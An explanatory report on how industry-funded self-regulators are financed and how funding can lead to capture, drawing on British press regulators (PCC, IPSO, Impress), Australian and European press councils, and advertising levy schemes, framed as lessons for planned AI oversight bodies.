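# How industry-funded self-regulators are financed, and what that predicts for AI oversight bodies

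## How industries pay for their own regulators

A self-regulator is a body that an industry sets up to write rules for it, hear complaints against it or police it. Press councils and many advertising standards authorities are examples. Most self-regulators get the bulk of their money from the companies they oversee. This saves taxpayers money but gives the companies some power over the people who judge them. Older industries have decades of experience with this problem, and the companies that build the most capable AI models are planning a self-regulator of their own.

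The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes, describes a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. At one end, firms write, monitor and enforce the rules alone. Further along, governments approve the rules or make membership a condition of a licence to trade.

### What the bodies do

A standard setter writes rules and mostly leaves enforcement to others. One example is the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules many countries use for company accounts. A complaints body judges a company's conduct only after someone objects to it. An inspector examines a company's books or procedures whether or not anyone has complained. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that has legal power over its members and is supervised by a government agency. ACT Wiki's *Self-regulatory organisation* gives FINRA, which regulates American brokers,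 as an example, though it uses the term more loosely, for any regulation of a trade by its own members.

One organisation may do several of these jobs, but each job exposes it to different pressures. A new accounting rule can annoy a whole industry, while a successful complaint annoys one company, which may be a large payer. A tight budget probably hurts inspection first, because outsiders don't notice a missed inspection, whereas a complainant who gets no answer is likely to protest. A broker that resents a fine from an SRO usually cannot leave the SRO without leaving the business.

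### The forms of payment

| Form | What it is | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Payments from members as members, usually scaled to size | The members or their trade association | Any member, by resigning |
| Levy | A fixed share of some activity, such as advertising spending | The industry or a public authority | Any payer, if the levy is voluntary; otherwise the authority behind it |
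| Statutory fee | A payment that the law requires, whether or not the payer approves of the regulator | The regulator, a ministry or the legislature | The legislature |
| Fee per case | A charge for each complaint or application | The body, often with outside approval | Any payer, if the scheme is voluntary; otherwise the authority behind it |
| Client-pays | The inspected party chooses and pays its own inspector | The two sides, by contract | The client, by hiring someone else |
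| Endowment | Capital or a long grant from a donor | The donor | Nobody, once the donor has handed over the capital; the donor, if the money comes in instalments |
| Public money | An allocation from taxes | The government or legislature | The government or legislature |

Whether a firm can choose not to pay its regulator matters more than what the payment is called. *Beyond Self-Regulation*, Graham Mather's submission to a judge-led inquiry into the British press, compared six British bodies. One of them, the Lending Standards Board, policed a voluntary code for lenders and collected £1.695 million in subscriptions in 2010. Its powers came from its contract with each subscribing lender, so a lender that ended the contract would have ended both its payments and the board's authority over it. Industry also funded PhonepayPlus, which regulated services that consumers buy through their phone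 bills, but Ofcom, the public communications regulator, approved its budget and had the final say on its policy.

Statutory fees are common among government regulators. The OECD's *Financial resources*, which reports a 2021 survey, found that half of 57 regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport were funded only by fees. Of the fee-funded regulators, 43% set the fee themselves and another 45% proposed it to a parliament or ministry. A legal duty to pay still has to be enforced. Albania's water regulator found the courts so slow that it now meets managers of utilities that have not paid to negotiate payment contracts.

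Fees per case tie a regulator's income to its workload. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to settle complaints against financial firms, is a public scheme rather than a self-regulator, but it publishes unusually clear figures. According to the service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget*, a firm pays £680 for each case beyond a small allowance. For 2025/26 the service had budgeted to close 270,000 cases and collect £124.8 million in case fees, but it later forecast about 216,000 closures and £92.9 million. A compulsory levy, £86 million in 2026/27, makes its income less dependent on the number of cases. The FCA (2026), the public regulator of British finance, published the final levy rates after a consultation.

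The ombudsman's fees also show how a body can keep its income separate from its verdicts. When a professional representative brings a complaint, the ombudsman receives £760 whoever wins. If the customer wins, the firm pays £680 and the representative £80; if the firm wins, it pays £500 and the representative £260. The Academy for Educational Development (2013) used this as a test of independence for energy regulators, whose funding should not depend on what they decide.

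Endowments and public money make a regulator depend on another funder instead of the industry. Impress, a British press regulator, relied on two charities when it had around 40 small publishers as members, and Press Gazette reported concerns that this funding compromised its independence. The Council for Healthcare Regulatory Excellence, which supervised the regulators of British health professions, received £2.1 million from the Department of Health in 2010–11 and more from the devolved governments, so ministers could cut its funding but doctors and dentists could not.

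### How money changes decisions

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates rather than the public. Money is one cause, and shared careers and dependence on the industry's expertise are others. Money can cause capture in four ways.

The most visible way a company can put pressure on a regulator it funds is to leave. A company that loses a ruling or tires of the expense may decide that membership isn't worth the dues, resign and stop paying. If the body's authority rests on a contract, its power over that company ends too. The remaining members must pay more or accept a smaller body, which gives each of them a reason to reconsider its own membership. Even a company that stays can influence the body through this withdrawal threat, as long as the staff believe it might leave or stop paying. Britain's Press Complaints Commission lost Northern & Shell, a major national newspaper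 group. The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press*, a chapter of the judge's 2012 report, counted the resulting gap in coverage among the commission's failures.

Payers who stay can instead limit the regulator by capping its budget, without interfering in any of its decisions. When their association fixes the total, the regulator's managers drop expensive work, mostly investigations, and keep the cheap work of answering letters. The Leveson Inquiry found that the press had paid the entire cost of the Press Complaints Commission but had not given it enough money to act as a credible regulator. The industry's plan for a successor would have left funding to the sole discretion of an industry body, which the inquiry judged incompatible with independence. How often the payers set the budget also matters. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point"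 for undue influence, and 90% of the public regulators in its survey faced one every year, compared with 88% in its earlier report, *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016).

Appointments are a third way for funders to influence a regulator. Funders who choose the chair and the board can pick people who share their view of how a reasonable regulator acts, and then don't need to pressure them. The press industry's funding body raised the commission's money and also had influence over the choice of the commission's chair and press members. At the Lending Standards Board, three of the eight directors were executives of the trade associations that sponsored the lending code and controlled its content. The independent chairman and the public interest directors together held four seats, one short of a majority.

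Funders' influence is hardest to document when staff soften decisions in advance. An official drafting a finding against a large payer knows that the payer might leave or argue for a smaller budget next year, so the official proposes mediation instead of a ruling, narrows the finding, or allows more time. No one has made a threat, so there is none on record. Outsiders can check whether a body seldom rules against its largest payers, but those payers may just have better lawyers and compliance departments. The Press Complaints Commission did not record a breach of its code where it could mediate a settlement. This is consistent with staff softening decisions, but equally consistent with the founders having designed the commission to mediate.

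### Three payers and a thousand

The strength of a withdrawal threat depends on payer concentration, the share of a body's income that comes from its few largest payers. If a body needs £3 million a year and has three members paying £1 million each, it loses a third of its income when one leaves, and the other two must each pay another £500,000, a 50% increase, to restore the budget. If a body with the same budget has a thousand members paying £3,000 each, one departure reduces its income by 0.1%, and the remaining 999 can make up the loss by paying about £3 more each.

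Reserves give a body time to adjust when it loses funding. The Financial Ombudsman Service aims to hold reserves worth three to five months of spending. With four months' reserves, the three-member body could maintain its spending for one year after a member left. After that, it would have to shrink or persuade the remaining members to pay more.

Real bodies fall between the two extremes. The IASC Foundation, the body behind the international accounting rules, expected an income of a little over £17 million in 2009, according to its paper *Securing a stable and independent basis of funding* (2009). Nearly a third of that, about £5.5 million, was to come from four audit firms voluntarily giving $2 million each. Losing one firm would have cost the foundation about 8% of its income, and the four acting together would have had almost as much weight as one member in the three-member example. Germany's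 contribution came from more than a hundred companies, each capped at €36,000, so none could supply more than about 3% of the German total.

Relying on a few large payers harms a regulator mainly when those payers are free to leave. About 100 businesses account for over 80% of the ombudsman's cases, but the law requires them to pay, though they can still lobby to change it.

Free riding, which means enjoying what a body achieves while others pay for it, works differently. Suppose the benefit to each company, perhaps a better name for the industry or the absence of a new law, is proportional to the body's budget. A company in the three-member body that stops paying saves £1 million and loses a third of its benefit. Paying is worthwhile only if the full benefit is worth more than £3 million to it, three times its dues. A company in the thousand-member body saves £3,000 and loses a thousandth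 of its benefit, so its threshold is also £3 million, but that is a thousand times its dues. Hardly any small company would value the body that highly, so the rest have a reason to stop paying. If 300 do, the body loses 30% of its income, even if it has no dispute with any of them.

When a self-regulator has only three members, a missing payment is obvious at once. The OECD lists a small number of firms among the conditions that help self-regulation, because cheats are easier to identify, but it also warns that a few dominant firms may run a scheme in their own favour. Its study deliberately collected mostly schemes that worked, so these points rest more on reasoning than on measurement. In one of the failures it describes, the American Direct Marketing Association let consumers join a list to avoid sales calls from 1985, but it could not punish firms that weren't members. The US government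 judged the scheme ineffective and replaced it with a binding rule.

A body funded by many small payers needs some way to compel them to pay. One of the IASC Foundation's funding principles was that a funding system should carry enough pressure to make free riding very difficult. A body with a few large payers can collect the money more easily, but a dispute with one of them is more likely to threaten its survival.

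### The usual safeguards

An arm's-length collector is a separate body that collects a regulator's funding, so that the regulator does not deal with the payers. British advertisers pay their levy this way, and phone networks collected the levy for PhonepayPlus. Separate collection makes it harder for the regulator's staff to favour good payers, particularly if the collector does not tell them who paid. It does not prevent a cap on the regulator's total funding, and a collector that the industry controls may impose one.

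Multi-year commitments make funders' threats to leave or cut the budget less immediate. The Leveson Inquiry recommended settlements of four or five years, negotiated well in advance, so that funders could not hold the regulator "to ransom". It also pointed out that the five-year contracts the industry had offered did not guarantee that the system would continue after the first five years.

A majority of independent board members reduces the payers' control over appointments, provided that someone else chooses those members. The inquiry wanted an appointment panel with a substantial majority from outside the press, and no serving editors on the board. Another method is to keep the people who handle money out of regulatory decisions. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Trustee—Role Specification*, the trustees of the accounting standard setter approve the budget and decide the basis for funding, but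 may not take part in technical decisions about the standards.

Requiring an outside body to approve a regulator's budget helps prevent both underfunding and overspending. Ofcom, for example, approved PhonepayPlus's budget. The OECD says regulators should not set their own fees without arm's-length oversight, and the Leveson Inquiry acknowledged that publishers would not join a body that cost too much. The inquiry proposed that the board and the industry agree the sum, and that the board certify that it was adequate.

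The last element is the backstop, a public authority that can act when the self-regulator fails or when companies ignore it. A backstop makes leaving less attractive, because a company that resigns may face a stricter regulator, but it gives little protection if no one expects the government to use it. The inquiry hoped that publishers would join voluntarily, but it said the government should be ready to consider a statutory regulator if they refused.

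### Five questions for each case

1. Who pays, and how much of the income comes from the largest few?
2. Must they pay, or can a dissatisfied payer leave and go on trading?
3. Who sets the budget, and for how many years at a time?
4. Who appoints the board and its chair?
5. What happened when the body acted against a large payer?

Readers can usually answer the first four questions from a body's written rules. The fifth requires a track record, which a young body may not have. If an older body has never acted against a large payer, readers can't tell from its record whether the companies behaved well or the staff were cautious.

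## Press councils in Britain, Australia and northern Europe

A press council hears complaints that a newspaper has got its facts wrong or invaded someone's privacy, and judges the paper against a code of conduct. Newspapers report on governments, so funding a council with public money might give ministers some power over their critics. Britain left the funding to publishers, who since 1990 have abandoned two councils and set up a third.

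### The Press Complaints Commission

The Press Council was the first council the British press industry abandoned. In 1990, after public anger over intrusive reporting, the home secretary told the industry that this was its last chance to avoid regulation by statute. The Press Council was willing to reform, but the industry withdrew its support and founded the Press Complaints Commission in 1991 (Puppis, Broughton Micova and Tambini, *Reforming the PCC*, 2012).

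A separate company, the Press Standards Board of Finance (Pressbof), raised a levy from publishers and passed the money to the commission, an arrangement the industry borrowed from advertising. The commission therefore did not bill newspapers itself, but publishers controlled Pressbof and were not obliged to pay.

In 1993 the lawyer David Calcutt reviewed the new body for the government and described it as "set up by the industry, financed by the industry, dominated by the industry". *IPSO* (Ramsay and Barnett, 2021), a critical study from the University of Westminster, applies the same words to the body that replaced it.

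Northern & Shell, which published the Daily Express and the Daily Star, showed how easily a publisher could leave the commission. Press Gazette reported that its owner, Richard Desmond, thought the commission an "old boys' club". The group stopped paying and its papers carried on as before, but from January 2011 the commission no longer ruled on complaints about them. Someone wronged by the Express could still write to the editor, but could get an independent judgement only by going to court, which was expensive.

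Phone hacking, not Desmond's exit, brought the commission down. In July 2011 it emerged that an investigator working for the News of the World had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, and the prime minister appointed Lord Justice Leveson to hold a public inquiry. In March 2012 the commission announced that it would close. But the Express group's exit had already removed the best argument for a voluntary system, which was that all the big publishers took part.

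Puppis and colleagues judged the commission, which had no power to punish anyone, less harshly than most people did at the time. They wrote that some observers had thought it a fairly successful mediator, given the limited scope and resources that publishers had granted it.

### What Leveson asked for

Leveson accepted industry funding but objected to the control that came with it. He proposed that publishers pay for the regulator but lose most of the influence their payments might give them.

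The Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press of October 2013 turned his recommendations into 29 criteria for a self-regulator, which the Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) reproduces. Under the first criterion, industry funding does not by itself count as industry influence. Other criteria cover the safeguards he recommended for appointments and budgets. The board is responsible for the standards code, and serving editors may advise on it but not have the decisive say.

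In July 2012, months before Leveson reported, the publishers sent his inquiry a draft scheme of their own. Leveson rejected it, but much of it reappeared in the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which most of the industry launched in September 2014. Ramsay and Barnett broke the draft into 84 components and found three-quarters of them in IPSO's founding documents. In a few places the industry had weakened its own draft. Ramsay and Barnett are hostile to IPSO, but anyone can check their comparison against the published texts.

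### IPSO and the company that pays for it

IPSO covers about 90% of national newspapers by circulation and most regional papers and magazines. The Regulatory Funding Company, which replaced Pressbof, raises a levy on IPSO's members. IPSO's *Who can join?* presents this arrangement as a way to secure IPSO's complete independence from the industry. Each publisher signs a five-year contract, so a proprietor in Desmond's position could no longer withdraw at will.

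The company also helps set IPSO's rules. Under its articles of association, the Regulatory Funding Company (2022) convenes the committee that writes the Editors' Code, against which IPSO judges newspapers. The committee writes the code, the company approves it and IPSO then adopts it, according to the membership agreement that IPSO (2025) offers to publishers. When the system began, the media law blog Inforrm (2014) reported that the company could also veto any arbitration service and any changes to IPSO's regulations.

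Publishers run the company. They nominated candidates for its first board, and Paul Vickers, who had led the industry group setting up IPSO, chose the members. The chief executive of the Telegraph group took the ninth and last seat. In *Press oligarchs, lobby gunslingers, and a tame industry 'watchdog'*, Sparkes, who campaigns for stricter press regulation, counted seven newspaper executives on a later board, along with Lord Black, the Conservative peer who had written the plan that Leveson rejected. Sparkes also noted that the company shared an address with the News Media Association, the publishers' lobby group.

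The payers sometimes want more from their regulator. Vickers once publicly accused IPSO of failing to set up a hotline for whistleblowers, according to Press Gazette's *Chair of IPSO funding body blasts press regulator*. But in the same dispute he pointed out that IPSO could not legally change its own rules "unilaterally". A company that only collected a levy would not need the power to approve rule changes.

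Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired civil servant, carried out IPSO's first external review in 2016. The publishers' association welcomed the review in *External Review Finds IPSO Stands Up To Scrutiny* (2016), although Pilling had recommended changes to the funding company's articles and the code committee's constitution.

IPSO's budget is small but steady. Its turnover was £2.98 million in 2024, up from £2.87 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The accounts don't break down income by publisher, so they don't show how much comes from the largest few. Retained earnings of £438,000 would have covered a little under two months' spending, well short of the three to five months that the Financial Ombudsman Service aims for.

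In September 2024 publishers agreed to protect IPSO's funding in real terms for five more years. IPSO can also request extra money for exceptional costs, as Russell reported in *Media regulator announces new five-year funding settlement* (2024). The five-year term meets Leveson's wish for long settlements. The extra money matters because a serious investigation of a national newspaper could easily use up IPSO's reserves. If publishers can refuse a request for it, they have some control over whether an expensive investigation happens.

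Alongside the settlement, IPSO announced that it had agreed with publishers to change its regulations so that it would spend less effort on complaints that did not identify a possible breach of the code. The change may be sensible, since IPSO receives thousands of these complaints. But a regulator that negotiates both its rules and its budget with the companies it regulates is in a poor position to ask for powers they would dislike.

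### A fine that nobody has paid

IPSO's most important new power was the standards investigation, which examines a publisher's general conduct instead of a single article. After an investigation, IPSO can fine the publisher up to £1 million. It has never opened one, so it has never issued a fine.

IPSO's best-known opportunity to launch a standards investigation concerned the Jewish Chronicle, but it chose to monitor and train the paper instead. Sir Bill Jeffrey, another retired civil servant, examined that decision in the second external review. He thought the chance of IPSO ever launching a standards investigation looked "remote", as Tobitt reported in *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation* (2023). The Jewish Chronicle is a small weekly, so fear of losing income can hardly explain IPSO's decision.

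IPSO's rules are a more likely explanation. IPSO may launch an investigation on its own initiative only where a failure is "serious and systemic", and Ramsay and Barnett found that industry representatives inserted this wording at the last minute. They leave open whether the wording or reluctance at IPSO did more to prevent investigations. If the wording did more, publishers did not have to pressure anyone after 2014, because they had limited the regulator's powers in advance.

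IPSO's handling of individual complaints is harder to judge. The figures below come from the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026).

| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.8% |

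IPSO reported 555 investigations for 2025, but that total includes 191 complaints of a kind it had not counted before. The table leaves out those 191 complaints.

IPSO reported that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended favourably for the complainant. The Press Recognition Panel answered that upheld complaints and settlements together made up less than 4% of all the complaints IPSO recorded that year. Both figures are correct, but the Panel's is a percentage of all complaints, including the thousands that IPSO turned away.

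Many of those complaints were never going to succeed. In 2024 IPSO closed 6,217 complaints without an investigation. It saw no possible breach of the code in 3,840 of them, complainants dropped another 804, and 185 concerned publications that IPSO does not regulate. A single article can also distort the figures. More than 1,000 people complained in 2024 about a Sun report on the death of a 14-year-old boy, and IPSO investigated none of those complaints because nobody had complained for the family or with its permission. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the influence of money.

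The results for each publisher are more useful, because they show how IPSO treated companies that presumably pay much of the levy. It does not seem to spare its largest members when someone brings it a good case. Of the 43 complaints it upheld in 2024, 26 were against three large groups: Reach (16), News UK (six) and Associated Newspapers (four). In 2022 a column in The Sun about the Duchess of Sussex drew about 25,000 complaints, and IPSO eventually ruled against the paper for sex discrimination. Publishers sometimes attack its rulings in print.

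The penalties were mild, however. In 17 of the 43 cases, IPSO accepted the remedy the publication had already offered. It ordered a correction in 22 and made the publication print the ruling in only four. IPSO cannot force a newspaper to apologise.

IPSO's defenders can point to Jeffrey, who found it well led and thought it had influenced the industry for the better. IPSO said his review had also examined its governance and funding and found that it operated independently. The Press Recognition Panel calls IPSO a de facto trade body, though the Panel has a stake in the argument because it oversees a system that IPSO has declined to join. Jeffrey's favourable view of the staff is compatible with the Panel's complaint about IPSO's powers, because well-meaning people can work independently within rules that publishers wrote to suit themselves.

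### Impress and the Mosley money

Impress, the other successor, met all the Charter's criteria and won recognition in October 2016. Its members were mostly small local publishers, whose subscriptions could not have kept it going. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's text, a charity called the Independent Press Regulation Trust agreed in 2015 to give Impress £3.8 million over four years. Another charity, the Alexander Mosley Charitable Trust, guaranteed the money. Its backer was Max Mosley, a former head of world motor racing whom a tabloid had exposed in a sting.

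The News Media Association, speaking for national publishers, argued that a regulator completely reliant on one wealthy man could not command public confidence, and it commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,632 adults to support its argument. City AM's *That don't impress me much* gave the results: 49% wanted the industry to pay for a press regulator, 25% preferred general taxation and 4% chose donations from wealthy individuals and trusts. The question did not test whether people would accept industry funding if publishers also controlled the rules. Only 1% of respondents put press regulation among their top priorities for the government.

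Impress has replied that the intermediate charity separates it from the donor, and that the funding agreement gives Mosley and his family no say in Impress's decisions. The association also went to court to overturn Impress's recognition. Two judges held in 2017 that all six of its main arguments were unfounded, and the association later dropped its appeal and paid the costs.

The publishers were partly right. Funding cannot be more concentrated than when it comes from a single donor, and a donor with a grievance against tabloids was a poor fit for a body that hoped tabloids would join. But Mosley owned none of the newspapers that Impress regulated, so he had no rulings to fear and little to gain by threatening to withdraw the money. The more serious danger was that the grant would run out. In 2025 the Press Recognition Panel accepted Impress's indicative budget up to March 2029 and was satisfied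 that its funding was adequate. The two sides had not negotiated a new funding settlement since the previous review.

Mosley's money also let Impress exist without the large newspapers, so nobody knows how Impress would behave if it had to rule against a company that paid a third of its budget.

Impress has since sought other work, opening Impress Dispute Resolutions in September 2026 to settle disputes between social media users in the European Union and the platforms they use (Impress Dispute Resolutions, 2026). Users pay nothing, and platforms pay the costs of decisions that go against them. If the service receives less when a platform wins, it has a financial reason to side with users. The Financial Ombudsman Service avoids this problem because it receives the same total fee whoever wins.

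### The penalty that never came into force

The Press Recognition Panel was created in November 2014 to decide which self-regulators meet the Charter's criteria, and it checks them again every few years. Self-regulators don't have to apply for recognition. Ministers have little power over the panel, since any change to the Charter needs a two-thirds majority in both Houses of Parliament and in the Scottish Parliament.

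Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to make publishers want recognition. Suppose someone sues a newspaper for libel and loses, after each side has spent £200,000. An English court would normally order the claimant to pay most of the newspaper's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay both sides' costs, £400,000, despite winning. Members of a recognised regulator would have been protected from such costs, partly because they had to offer cheap arbitration.

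This would have been a strong incentive, and publishers fought it for a decade. They argued that it would force them into a system with state backing, and that people with hopeless claims could bankrupt a local paper. According to the Press and Journal, a Scottish daily, publishers called it an attempt to "blackmail" newspapers into joining Impress. A publisher that objected to Mosley's patronage had a real grievance, because Impress was the only recognised regulator. The obvious reply was that the industry could have reformed IPSO or founded another body that met the criteria.

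Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in May 2024, just before a general election. The government had defeated an earlier amendment that would have kept the protection for members of a recognised regulator and dropped only the penalty for everyone else. In its *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025), the Press Recognition Panel complained that publishers could now stay out of independent regulation without consequence, as all the large national titles had done.

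The existence of IPSO, which the industry had designed and set up, helped to remove the threat. The Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024) recorded that during the debates on repeal, ministers repeatedly argued that the measures Parliament had voted for were unnecessary because IPSO already regulated much of the press.

Publishers signed the five-year settlement four months after the repeal, when they might have been expected to cut IPSO's budget. This is decent evidence that they had reasons to support IPSO besides fear of section 40. Membership lets a newspaper distinguish itself from unregulated websites, and Ramsay and Barnett expected new laws on online harm to give special protection to publishers that follow a recognised code. Publishers may also have wanted to discourage a future government from trying a similar measure.

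Rewards may yet persuade publishers to join a recognised regulator, which the penalty failed to do. In June 2026 the government proposed making content from "trustworthy" news publishers easier to find on video and social platforms (Tobitt, *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*, 2026). In October the Press Recognition Panel asked what should qualify a publisher for such benefits, and what might persuade more publishers to join a recognised regulator (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026). If the government accepts membership of IPSO as proof of trustworthiness, publishers will have even less reason to seek recognition. If it insists on a regulator that meets the Charter's criteria, they will have their first strong incentive to do so since the repeal.

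### Australia

The Australian Press Council depended on a handful of publishers for its money, most of which came from News Limited and Fairfax Media. In 2011 the Australian government asked Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge, to examine media regulation. He reported in February 2012 that the council lacked the resources and powers it needed, and that a system in which publishers could leave or cut their payments at will was not good enough. He recommended replacing the council with a statutory body that the government would fund and whose decisions courts could enforce.

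Publishers treated this as a plan for state control of the press. The government did not adopt it, and a milder set of reforms failed in Parliament the next year. But the threat of legislation, while it lasted, led the main publishers to agree in 2012 to give the Press Council more money and to accept a rule requiring members to give four years' notice before leaving.

Seven West Media, which owned the main daily newspaper in Western Australia, refused and left the council that year to set up its own complaints body, the Independent Media Council. A publisher that had found the national council too demanding could thus choose and pay the people who judged its papers.

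Australia's four-year notice period makes a publisher's threat to leave much weaker, because a publisher that resigns over a ruling must keep paying, and the council can keep judging it, for another four years. IPSO's five-year contracts have a similar effect, but it weakens as they near expiry, since a publisher with six months left can threaten not to renew. The Australian notice period is the same whenever a dispute arises. Neither arrangement binds a publisher that refuses to sign in the first place.

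### State money in northern Europe

Puppis and colleagues compared press councils across Europe in 2012 and found that most had no state involvement. In Germany, Finland, Austria and the Flemish part of Belgium, taxes paid part of the cost, but the state had no further role. This arrangement falls between industry funding and state control, which British publishers often treat as the only options.

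Since 1976, Germany has paid its press council a grant under a law that ties the money to the council's work on complaints. Publishers and journalists run the council together, with no public members and none chosen by the state, so the subsidy has not diluted the industry's control. In Finland, too, public money supplements what the media pay.

In 2012, Sweden's press council was partly funded by a modest charge on newspapers that lost a case. It was the only council in the comparison that could fine a newspaper. The charge makes the publishers who cause the most work pay more. It also gives the council a small incentive to rule against them, though the amount is probably too low to matter much. In Britain, IPSO can fine a publisher £1 million but never has, whereas the Swedish council has routinely levied its small charges.

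Denmark went furthest towards compulsion. Its press council exists by law, and publishers cannot escape its jurisdiction by resigning, so Desmond's tactic would not have worked there. The state also helps choose the council's members. Among the countries Puppis and colleagues compared, only Luxembourg did the same.

On this evidence, state funding did not bring state influence, at least not in the councils' formal rules. Germany and Finland funded their councils but took no seats on them. Denmark's government had a role in appointments, but that role came from the law that created the council, not from a subsidy. A government can therefore legislate for influence over a press regulator without funding it.

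Puppis and colleagues compared the councils' constitutions and procedures but did not study whether councils treated newspapers that supported the government more leniently. They also wrote their brief to recommend a role for the state in British reform. The countries they studied have long traditions of press freedom, and the same grant could be dangerous where ministers are used to punishing critics. Partial funding offers some protection, because a council that loses a quarter of its income can survive while it looks for other funding. It would offer less if publishers came to rely on the subsidy and stopped paying their share.

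Public money did not make the councils bold either. Two-thirds of the European councils could open a case without a complaint, but they rarely did. Half could not make a newspaper publish a ruling against it. IPSO's failure to launch an investigation therefore looks less unusual beside these councils, and publishers' control of its funding cannot be the whole reason for it. Press councils of every kind seem to see their main job as handling complaints. Journalists sit on most of them and may be reluctant to investigate another newspaper without a complaint, whoever funds the council.

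The Danish model has supporters in Britain. The legal scholar Paul Wragg argues that voluntary regulation of the press has failed and that membership should be compulsory. Coe (2023), in *Press regulation in the United Kingdom in a changed media ecosystem*, finds this plausible for established newspapers but not for bloggers and citizen journalists, who can do just as much harm. Coe would prefer to overhaul the voluntary system. Compulsory membership would solve the problem that Desmond exposed, but the state would have to define who is a publisher, which is harder now that publishing no longer requires a printing press.

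## Advertising standards bodies and the levy on advertising

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges a company's advertisements whether or not the company helps fund it, and it does not know which advertisers pay. Advertisers therefore cannot escape its regulation by refusing to pay, as Richard Desmond escaped press regulation.

The advertising industry founded the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write a code for advertisements, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) a year later to apply it. CAP's members are trade bodies and other industry organisations. The ASA's Council decides whether an advertisement broke the code, but two-thirds of its 12 members must be independent of advertising, according to a court judgment published by the National Archives.

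### From the invoice to the regulator

Large advertisers usually buy space through a media agency, a firm that deals with newspapers, broadcasters and websites for them. The agency automatically adds a 0.1% levy to its invoice. Every quarter it passes the money to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof) or, for television and radio, to the Broadcast Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Basbof). These two arm's-length collectors fund the ASA and CAP. The ASA says neither it nor the collectors know which advertisers pay.

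If a supermarket spends £600,000 on posters and newspapers and £400,000 on television, its agency adds £600 for Asbof and £400 for Basbof, a total of £1,000. If the supermarket spends the whole £1 million on direct mail instead, the rate is 0.2% and Royal Mail collects £2,000.

The levy is voluntary, but advertisers have to opt out of it, according to the International Council for Advertising Self-Regulation's *How are Self-Regulatory Organizations financed?* (2018), which compares 48 countries. Having to opt out discourages free riding. Someone at the supermarket would have to notice the £1,000 charge, question it and tell the agency to remove it, and few finance departments will do that to save a thousandth of the campaign's cost.

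Anonymity also weakens an advertiser's threat to stop paying. An advertiser that loses a ruling can withhold the levy in protest, but the ASA will not know unless the advertiser announces it, and the advertiser must still follow the code. A more serious danger is that agencies or trade associations might turn against the levy together, which anonymity does not prevent. The ASA acknowledges that its authority depends on the industry's long-term commitment.

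The industry has not deprived the ASA of money in recent years. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Asbof | 6.397 | 6.967 | 7.130 |
| From Basbof | 3.098 | 3.665 | 3.992 |
| Other income | 0.675 | 0.725 | 1.451 |
| Total income | 10.170 | 11.358 | 12.573 |
| Spending | 10.291 | 11.603 | 12.707 |

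The ASA's income grew by 24% in two years. Most of the extra money from the collectors in 2024 paid for a planned increase in staff, according to the ASA's *2024 Financial Report*. The ASA still made a small loss in each of the three years. Its income is about four times that of IPSO, the press regulator, which has far fewer payers.

### Which cases each model attracts

ICAS found levies in only six countries. Advertising bodies in 32 countries were funded mainly by membership fees, and those in the remaining ten had other sources of funding.

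Australian advertisers pay half the British rate, 0.05%, or A$500 on a campaign of A$1 million. Media agencies collect it there too, and it covers every medium, according to the AANA's *The Media Levy*. The AANA, the national advertisers' association, writes the codes. A separate body runs a panel of members of the public that decides complaints, and it describes the panel as independent of both the industry and the AANA in Ad Standards' *What is self-regulation?*

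Under a levy, complaining is free, so people complain about whatever misleads or offends them, including advertisements that no competitor would bother to challenge. The regulator gains nothing by finding for either side. But each complaint takes staff time without adding to its budget, so a busy regulator has a reason to settle cases informally or close them early.

ASA New Zealand's *Self-regulation and the Industry Levy* describes how the body combines a levy on advertisers with subscriptions from members. Media owners also support it directly, according to ICAS. Consumers can complain for free, so the body attracts much the same cases as the British and Australian systems. The subscriptions give media companies a more visible role as funders, which is useful because the regulator needs their cooperation to keep banned advertisements out of circulation. But media companies also earn money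 from advertisements, so they may not want the regulator to be too strict.

ICAS reported in 2018 that the American self-regulator, by contrast, got its income mainly from fees for services, such as handling complaints by one company about another's advertising. The main American body, the National Advertising Division, belongs to a non-profit called BBB National Programs.

A body funded by complainants' fees tends to get disputes between large companies about product tests, comparisons and claims to be the best. If a false claim about a detergent costs a rival manufacturer $2 million in sales, the rival has good reason to pay for a hearing, but if it costs a million shoppers $2 each, no shopper will pay a fee to recover $2. In the disputes that are heard, the competitor often has the expertise to show that a claim is false. Such a body is worse at catching an exaggeration that a whole industry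 uses, since every likely complainant is also making it. Trade associations pay the American body to monitor some kinds of advertising, which may catch some of the claims that no one pays to challenge.

Fees from complainants also give the regulator a reason to please them, though a weaker one than it may seem. A company that complains this year may have to defend its own advertising next year, so both sides need to trust the regulator. ICAS found that the main income of the self-regulator in the Philippines included penalties for breaking its rules, as well as fees for screening advertisements and hearing competitors' complaints. This arrangement is more awkward because the regulator, like Sweden's press council, earns more when it finds violations.

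### Enforcement without fines

The ASA cannot fine an advertiser, but it publishes its rulings every week, and the ASA and CAP website has separate lists of online advertisers and influencers that have not complied. A critical ruling can mean embarrassing headlines and a wasted campaign for a well-known brand, but a small online seller with no reputation to protect may not care.

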